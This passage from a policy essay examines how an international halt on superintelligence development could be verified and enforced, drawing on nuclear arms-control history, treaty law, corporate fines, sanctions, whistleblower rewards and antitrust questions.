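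According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch had made stricter an earlier American report that relied more on cooperation than on punishment. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how that report would have spread the authority's reactors and plants among several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, no country would start the next arms race far ahead of the others.

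The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed his own plan five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months after the treaty took effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

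Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack, and that any international authority would really be under American control. In December, ten countries voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have helped. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials were lukewarm too, because they expected their monopoly to last for years, though it ended in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Boudreaux with a lesson for AI, that a rival will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. A halt would do this to some extent, since it would leave the United States with better models and far more chips than China.

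### How the superpowers enforced their treaties

The nuclear treaties that Washington and Moscow later signed with each other relied on reciprocity. If one government broke a treaty, it could expect the other to stop complying too. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider fear of this response essential to compliance. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

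The threat can also fail, as it did with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

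In July 2014 the US State Department formally found that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of its own breaches, including the use of missile-defence launchers that could fire banned weapons. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. The United States then restricted trade with two Russian companies and began research on a similar missile. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 it suspended its obligations. Russia then did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Later that month the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

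Five years of pressure failed to make Russia give up the missile. Russia had more use for such missiles on land than the United States, which could launch similar ones from ships and aircraft. China gave American officials another reason to leave the treaty, since it had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, broke down more gradually. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States responded by withholding its own data and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas. Russia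 said it would still respect the limits, and American officials reported no large excess before the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020, but its limits lasted almost six more years. Each country could still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and a few dozen extra warheads would not have won a nuclear war. A halt would be more vulnerable if inspections stopped, because a secret training run is harder to see than a silo and might matter much more than a few dozen warheads.

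Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that cheating need not end cooperation. Their example is the INF Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed while they were still arguing about the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They want treaties to include milder responses to violations, because withdrawal, the usual punishment, destroys the whole agreement.

In April 2026, researchers at a workshop run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden examined the centre's records of arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how they check compliance. Nearly 40% have no oversight. The others rely on consultation, governments' own reports or independent verification. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none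 in the 2000s.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, a second team at the workshop, scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. It gave most weight to how many verification methods an agreement uses and how much inspectors can see. The table lists some of the scores and what became of each agreement.

| Agreement | Verification score | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
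| START I (1991) | 58.7 | Expired in 2009; New START replaced it |
| New START (2010) | 56.8 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.7 | Ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of a breach |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.8 | Still in force |

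None of the four treaties with the highest scores still operates, so good verification evidently cannot keep a great power in a treaty it wants to leave. Strict inspections did not cause these treaties to end, however, and the scores depend on weights that the team chose. The team attributes the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to symmetry, because each country had the same reason to demand inspections and the same ability to insist on them.

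### Inspection and military secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between inspection and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but what they learn must not help their own government so much in a war that the inspected state would be safer without the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. In the earlier calculation, where members had an 80% chance of stopping a cheat, honest membership was worth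 only about 1.7 more than staying out, so inspections that exposed secrets worth 2 would have kept states from joining.

Their most striking example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service in the 1990s even though, by their account, he had no banned weapons left to hide. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

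Governments have found two ways to verify arms agreements without exposing military secrets. They can limit only what outsiders can already see. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to agree on aircraft. Governments can also narrow the inspections. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

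A data centre is as easy to find as a missile silo, but it mixes permitted and forbidden work, as a biotechnology plant does. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an analysis for the website War on the Rocks, considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. Such records could reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power, how often its machines fail and which sites serve its military. Before handing over records, each government would also have to consider what a future AI system might infer from them.

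Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access to its records, so its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software that finds a hidden training run can also find other secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about arms control in general.

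Daley's remedy is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country check what was disclosed. Engineers are working on tools for this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence of what a cluster of chips has been doing, without relying on hardware that both sides trust. The paper does not address how to find undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres. This would protect secrets, but a government would probably choose one of those sites to hide a forbidden training run.

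Daley assumes that both countries keep developing AI, so inspectors could steal the latest training methods. If both had halted development, inspectors would have fewer new methods to steal, though military secrets would still be at risk.

### What the law allows and what a veto changes

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out what a state may do when another breaks a treaty. If one party to a two-country treaty commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty has more members, the others may do the same by unanimous agreement. A single member may also suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes every member's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty to halt superintelligence would probably qualify.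 The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

Countermeasures are a milder response. A state harmed by a breach may withhold something it owes the offender until the offender complies. It must normally ask the offender to comply first, avoid force, and keep its response proportionate and, where possible, reversible. The United States justified withholding New START data in 2023 as a countermeasure, and said it would share the data again if Russia returned to compliance.

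If one state broke the halt, the other would need to choose carefully what to withhold in response. If the United States answered a forbidden Chinese training run with one of its own, it would add to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. It could first stop selling chips or renting out computing power to China. Withholding inspection data would be riskier, because China would know less about what the United States was doing and might assume the worst.

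A state can take these steps without a vote by any council, though it breaks the law itself if its accusation is wrong. Critics of Baruch, including the journalist Walter Lippmann, said in 1946 that the veto hardly mattered because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could rearm or go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Similarly, under the MIRI draft, China's veto could not stop the United States from suspending its obligations.

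A veto makes it harder to convince other countries that a violation has occurred. NATO's members jointly declared Russia in breach of the INF Treaty only in December 2018, more than four years after the United States did. Under a halt, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to be convinced faster than that so that they could cut off supplies to a violator. Without an accepted finding, the accused country could also claim that its accuser had broken the treaty by suspending it.

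The United States and China could give up their vetoes over fact-finding while keeping their vetoes over penalties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They suggest that anomalies in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Neither country would like accepting inspections it could not block, but both would be giving up less than Baruch asked of the Soviet Union, because no punishment would follow automatically.

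### An unexplained data centre in Texas

Suppose both countries have joined a halt under the MIRI draft's rules, and somebody in Texas secretly starts a training run on 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, the run will take 116 days. On day 45, a Chinese satellite detects heat from an unregistered building using about 150 megawatts. Analysts spend two weeks ruling out other explanations, and China files a complaint on day 60.

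The American government has five days to explain. If a company has failed to register the building, the government can admit it and let inspectors in, and the treaty works as intended. Suppose instead it says the building is a codebreaking centre. It could say this whether or not it was true, so China can't rely on the explanation and asks for an inspection on day 66.

If the United States agrees, inspectors can count the chips and examine the cables between them without reading any data. The cables can point to training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model, at least with the methods of 2025. If the inspectors find a forbidden run that the government didn't know about, the government can shut it down and prosecute those responsible. But a government that ordered the run will refuse the inspection, and a government protecting a real codebreaking centre might refuse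 too. China would be unable to tell the two apart, and could misjudge the United States as American officials misjudged Saddam Hussein.

On day 70 China responds by closing some of its own sites to inspectors and suspending its reports. China can reverse these steps, and they might persuade an American government that wanted to save the treaty. But they don't slow the run, which has 46 days left, and the United States now knows less about China.

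On day 80 China restarts development with 100,000 chips. It finishes on day 196, 80 days after the Americans. To finish at the same time, it would need about 320,000 chips. A rival so far behind would not deter an American government that expected to control a superintelligence. It might deter one that feared losing control, because a second hurried project would add to the danger. But China would run the same risk by carrying out its threat.

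The agreement therefore depends mainly on what happens when China asks for the inspection, because suspending obligations later would be too slow a response. The treaty could be improved by requiring the host to shut down a disputed site if inspectors have not entered within three days of a request. Satellites could confirm that the building had gone cold without revealing what its chips had been doing, so the host could not refuse on grounds of secrecy. Either country might abuse the rule to shut down the other's military computers, so the treaty would have to limit how often each could use it. Refusing to shut down would be much stronger evidence of cheating than refusing entry, and it would come on day 69, with nearly seven weeks left to act.

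### Whether either country would keep its word

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts and officials make the United States comply. They argue that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind. They also call verification "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They would rather deny China chips and have the United States move as fast as possible.

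Dodge and Hochberg's point about domestic law is serious. An American president who ordered a secret training run would have to worry about Congress, journalists and employees who object, while Chinese leaders would worry much less. Their argument about verification is weaker against a halt, which would police the chips and large training runs needed to make new models and leave most uses of existing ones alone. They themselves describe hardware as the most visible part of the industry. They also cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, but as they say, other governments knew about them and lacked the will to respond.

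Their alternative is also temporary. They cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and chipmaking could last five to ten years. After that, the United States would no longer be able to hold China back, and China would have made no commitments.

Others doubt that Washington would bind itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. For Beijing, open withdrawal by the United States is a more likely danger than secret cheating. The United States left the INF Treaty, the Iran deal and the Open Skies Treaty, all within about two and a half years. Inspections guard against secret cheating, but guarding against open withdrawal calls for a long notice period and benefits that stop when a country leaves.

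Neither doubt rules out an agreement, because governments can cooperate without trusting each other. Coe and Vaynman point out that if monitoring is good enough for a state to detect cheating and respond at once, it doesn't matter whether its rival would like to cheat. Egel and Vaynman add that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty at a tense time. Wan, Tefera and colleagues partly disagree, because they think strong verification needs mutual trust as well as mutual vulnerability.

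Fear of losing control could also partly substitute for trust. In the earlier calculation, a government that feared catastrophe enough would comply without penalties, and its rival could rely on that fear more than on a promise. But both governments would have to be afraid. Daley notes that if a large lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, the leading country has little reason to accept even monitoring. In 1946 Stalin did not seem to fear an atomic arms race, and most American officials were confident of winning one. Trump's talk of winning the AI race is closer to that confidence than to the fear a halt would require.

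## Making companies and researchers comply

A government that intends to keep a halt must still control its own companies, and joining the treaty may not be enough to bind them. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* that American courts cannot enforce a treaty as domestic law unless its terms provide for this or Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to write its bans into their criminal law, but two decades after it took effect, dozens of members still had gaps in those laws. Such delays would be more dangerous with AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

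A ban on research is harder to write into law than a ban on large training runs. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI, but the courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A researcher who wanted to publish a better training method could raise the same free-speech objection.

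### How large a fine would have to be

The fines in current American AI laws are tiny relative to the value of the companies they apply to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same ceiling. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. For someone with $1 million in savings, a fine of the same proportion would be 57 cents. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither forbids a training run.

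The European Union's AI Act ties fines to a company's size. A developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from sale in Europe, though this would do little to deter a company that trains a model in secret for its own use.

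A fine would have to be much larger to deter a forbidden training run. Suppose the run would add a tenth, or $175 billion, to the value of a $1.75 trillion company. If officials who catch the company also delete the model, the fine has to be at least $175 billion × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the chance of catching the company in time. If the company keeps what it gained, for example because its staff have learned the method, the fine has to be at least $175 billion ÷ p.

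| Chance of catching the company | Fine needed if it loses the gain | The same fine as a share of the company's value | Fine needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $19 billion | 1% | $194 billion |
| 75% | $58 billion | 3% | $233 billion |
| 50% | $175 billion | 10% | $350 billion |
| 25% | $525 billion | 30% | $700 billion |
| 10% | $1,575 billion | 90% | $1,750 billion |

A European fine of 3% of annual sales would match even the smallest of these fines only if the company had sales of about $650 billion a year. Few companies could pay $58 billion in cash. John Coffee, an American law professor, suggested in 1981 that companies should pay very large penalties by issuing new shares to the state. A company could hand over 3% or 10% of its shares without closing its data centres or dismissing its safety staff, though the cost would fall on pension funds as well as on the managers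 who ordered the run.

Small companies are harder to deter with fines. A fine could take at most $1 billion from a start-up worth that much, so if the start-up hoped to gain $175 billion, a fine would deter it only if officials were almost certain to catch it. Like sanctions on a government, a fine would also fail to deter leaders who expected to control a superintelligence before the fine was due.

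### Cutting a company off

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, paid a record fine but changed how it was run only after it lost its suppliers. In March 2017 it admitted to illegally sending American technology to Iran and lying to investigators. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of it suspended, and promised to discipline the employees responsible. Instead it paid most of them their full bonuses and falsely told American officials that it had punished them.

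In April 2018 the US Commerce Department issued a denial order that barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and employ compliance officers chosen by the US government for ten years. The department lifted the order in July.

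The penalty almost destroyed a company with about 75,000 employees, and Trump rescued it while negotiating with Xi over trade. An AI company whose models run in hospitals and government offices could expect a similar rescue. Under a halt, a denial order would be more credible if it cut off the company's supply of new chips and barred new training, but let the company keep serving customers with existing models.

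Banks can be cut off too. In 2014 BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, pleaded guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion, far more than it could have earned in fees, and New York's banking regulator barred it from settling some dollar payments for a year. BNP moved its sanctions oversight to New York, and other European banks became so cautious that many refused lawful business with Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal. If a halt made lenders that cautious, they might also refuse to finance permitted data centres, and members would lose part of their reward for joining.

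BNP had broken American law because the payments went through New York. Secondary sanctions, like those on Iran, could also penalize a bank, insurer or cloud company for dealing with a developer that broke the halt, even if the dealings had no connection to the United States.

Fines in the chip trade have been smaller than BNP's. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of hard drives without licences. Officials said the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the drives. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, pleaded guilty in 2025 and paid about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the machines it had shipped to SMIC without permission. Officials based these penalties on past sales. A secret training run involves no sale, so a law to enforce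 a halt would need to base fines on something else, such as the company's share value.

Licences let a regulator act before proving a crime. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present, and that two resident inspectors work at each commercial nuclear power plant. A government could license every large cluster of chips on similar terms and order a cluster to shut down if its operator turned inspectors away. The company would lose money with each day of delay, whereas delay usually helps it in a court case.

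### Getting evidence from inside

In the table above, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% cuts the necessary fine by almost nine-tenths. Research on corporate crime also suggests that punishment works poorly without inspection. In a 2014 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Sally Simpson and colleagues examined how new laws, punishments, inspections and other official action affected companies and, separately, individuals. Most single measures had small or inconsistent effects, often too small to distinguish from zero. In 2016 Natalie Schell-Busey and much the same team found that a mix of measures, such as inspections together with penalties and education, reduced offending most consistently.

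Few of the studies were experiments, and regulators tend to inspect the worst companies, which can make inspection look useless. A 2012 study in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem by comparing 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces it had not inspected. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. These results are a fair guide to whether inspections would make companies register chips and keep honest records. They are a poorer guide to whether inspections would stop a chief executive from starting a secret training run, because that is a rarer and more deliberate act than leaving a machine unguarded.

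Employees often know about a company's decision to break the treaty before any inspector does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one of them. These totals do not measure how much fraud the awards prevented. A 2010 study of large American corporate frauds by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales gives better evidence of whether rewards work. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where informants can often claim part of the money that the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

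An AI researcher who reports an employer may give up shares worth many millions of dollars, so awards to whistleblowers would have to be large. A tenth of a $19 billion fine would be ample. But the best tips would stop a project before it had done anything to justify such a fine, so a halt would also need a fund to pay for early warnings.

Outside evaluators already work inside some companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development, because the evaluators can assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering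 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

Evaluators like these could notice a forbidden project that would not show up in satellite images, such as a research team working on a much cheaper training method. But the companies chose them and agreed what they may look at. Under a halt, a government should appoint the evaluators, and they would need to report to it. Companies should not be able to redact the size of a training run. Evaluators would still miss work that a company had moved to a secret affiliate.

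Washington has begun to make outside checks compulsory. The White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report. Three bills before Congress would go further, and they think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest. It would:

- place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff
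- let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous
- make developers liable for unintended things that their models do to third parties
- let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models.

The power to set such bounds comes closest to what a halt would need. Hashim and colleagues interpret it as broad enough to ban fully automated AI research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, but it would not stop anyone from training one. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

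The SAFE AI Act has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), one of the Democrats promised civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. States could set stricter rules. The act is still a discussion draft, and apart from the emergency powers, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If training methods kept improving at the rate cited in the MIRI draft, a company would by then need about a fifth as much computing to train an equally capable model.

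### Why a company might want a binding limit

AI companies describe their position in much the same way as the economist Thomas Schelling described that of ice hockey players in 1973. Many players thought it foolish to play without a helmet, but a player who wore one alone gave up a small advantage. Schelling explained that many would therefore not wear one by choice, but would welcome a rule that made everyone do so. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

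A company has little to lose by making such an offer if it thinks the others will refuse, so the laws it lobbies for are better evidence of what it wants. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic's bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in*. Anthropic may still want stricter limits once its competitors face them too, but it did not include them in this draft.

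#### Competition law

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking American competition law. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that pauses by itself under public pressure runs little risk. The risk is greater if several companies each hire the same auditor, whose tests decide when they all pause, and greatest if they sign a formal agreement. The promises, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold would also prove an illegal agreement in court.

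Pleading safety might not help in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that a slowdown agreed among the companies makes their paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

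Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for one. Senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the Trump administration was hostile to a broad one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse. Most of the competition experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Many of them would instead welcome guidance from the competition agencies, such as a prompt official opinion on a specific plan.

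A halt required by law would avoid most of this antitrust problem. Felstead points out that companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so a statute ordering all of them to stop would protect them better than any antitrust waiver. It would also bind a competitor that had refused to join a voluntary agreement.

#### Paying for stranded investment

Companies would resist a halt less if it did not ruin their investors. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, and after years in court it agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. One of them, Vattenfall of Sweden, had also sued Germany before an international tribunal under a treaty that protects foreign investors. Treaty members would need to rule out such claims among themselves, or foreign investors could make the halt very expensive.

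Data centres would keep much of their value because they could still run existing models. Suppose a company has spent $50 billion on a training site that is worth $35 billion for permitted work. The government could pay the difference in ten yearly instalments of $1.5 billion and stop paying if the company broke the rules. Compensating shareholders for the profits they had hoped to make from superintelligence would cost far more, perhaps $175 billion for the company in the earlier example. A government would also have little reason to replace profits from something it considered too dangerous to build.

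### Researchers and informants

Penalties on a company do not always deter the executives who make its decisions, because shareholders bear the loss and an executive may leave with a fortune before the company is fined. A prison sentence is harder to shift onto others. Under US export law, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors have brought such charges over smuggled AI chips.

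Prosecutors usually have to prove what an executive knew. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress he had been unaware of chips going to China through Megaspeed. In accounting, American law addresses this problem by requiring the heads of listed companies to certify their accounts, and wilfully certifying false ones carries up to 20 years in prison. A halt could require company heads to certify each year how their companies had used their chips, which would make it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

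The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Their draft would let American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do forbidden research, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might hire them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on an unusual method with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

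The draft treaty gives informants strong protection. Members must void any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, prevent retaliation against them and their relatives, and offer them asylum and safe travel. Mistreating an informant would itself violate the treaty. An Iraqi case shows why asylum matters. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to UN inspectors, and the Iraqi government then handed over a large store of documents it had hidden. He went home the next year after receiving a pardon and was killed within days.

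Most researchers would need a new job more than asylum. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of scientists to do peaceful research.

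The evidence suggests that the Western grants helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and reported in 2005 that about 20% would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing to. But the survey measured only what people said they would do, and the scientists who won grants may already have differed from the rest. Grants also went to people who posed little danger. In 2007 US government auditors found that more than half of the scientists supported by a related US programme had claimed no weapons experience. Russia left the centre in 2015, after its relations with the West had soured, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

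A similar centre for AI would be affordable. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about 0.3% of what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. But Soviet scientists needed the wages, whereas many AI researchers are already rich and work on advanced models because they find it exciting or important. They might care more about having a good problem to work on, such as medical AI or methods for controlling future systems. The few hundred most important researchers might refuse even that, and the threat of prosecution would have to deter them.

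### Companies that leave and companies with a state behind them

A developer could try to escape the law by moving to a country that has not joined the treaty. It could not easily take its data centres or a registered stock of chips, but its researchers could fly out with the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

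Governments can keep some hold on citizens who leave. In October 2022 the United States required Americans anywhere in the world to have a licence before they helped Chinese factories make advanced chips, and many American engineers at Chinese chip companies stopped work or resigned. Governments enforcing a halt could use the same kind of rule, and could also freeze the assets a departing founder left behind, which would usually include shares in the company. Extradition would be harder, because a country normally hands over a suspect only if the act is also a crime under its own law. A country outside the treaty that wanted the researchers could protect them, and the remaining defence would be to keep chips from reaching that country.

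A government may be paying state-backed companies to do the forbidden work, and fining a company it owns only moves public money from one account to another. Foreign governments can hurt a company that depends on foreign suppliers by cutting it off from them, as happened to ZTE. Huawei survived a similar cut-off because it had more money, more engineers and strong support from Beijing. Since 2021, China has also had laws that let its companies sue firms that obey foreign sanctions against them, so a bank with branches in China and the sanctioning country could be punished whether or not it obeyed the sanctions.

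The Chinese government can control its companies when it wants to. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group, a payments company, two days before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest in history. The next spring they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, and Alibaba accepted the fine without appealing. If a large forbidden training run continued at a Chinese company after other treaty members had reported it, those members could reasonably assume that the government had chosen to allow it. The same would be true of an American company working under a secret contract with the Pentagon. In either case the other members would gain little by pursuing the company and would have to treat the run as a breach by the state.
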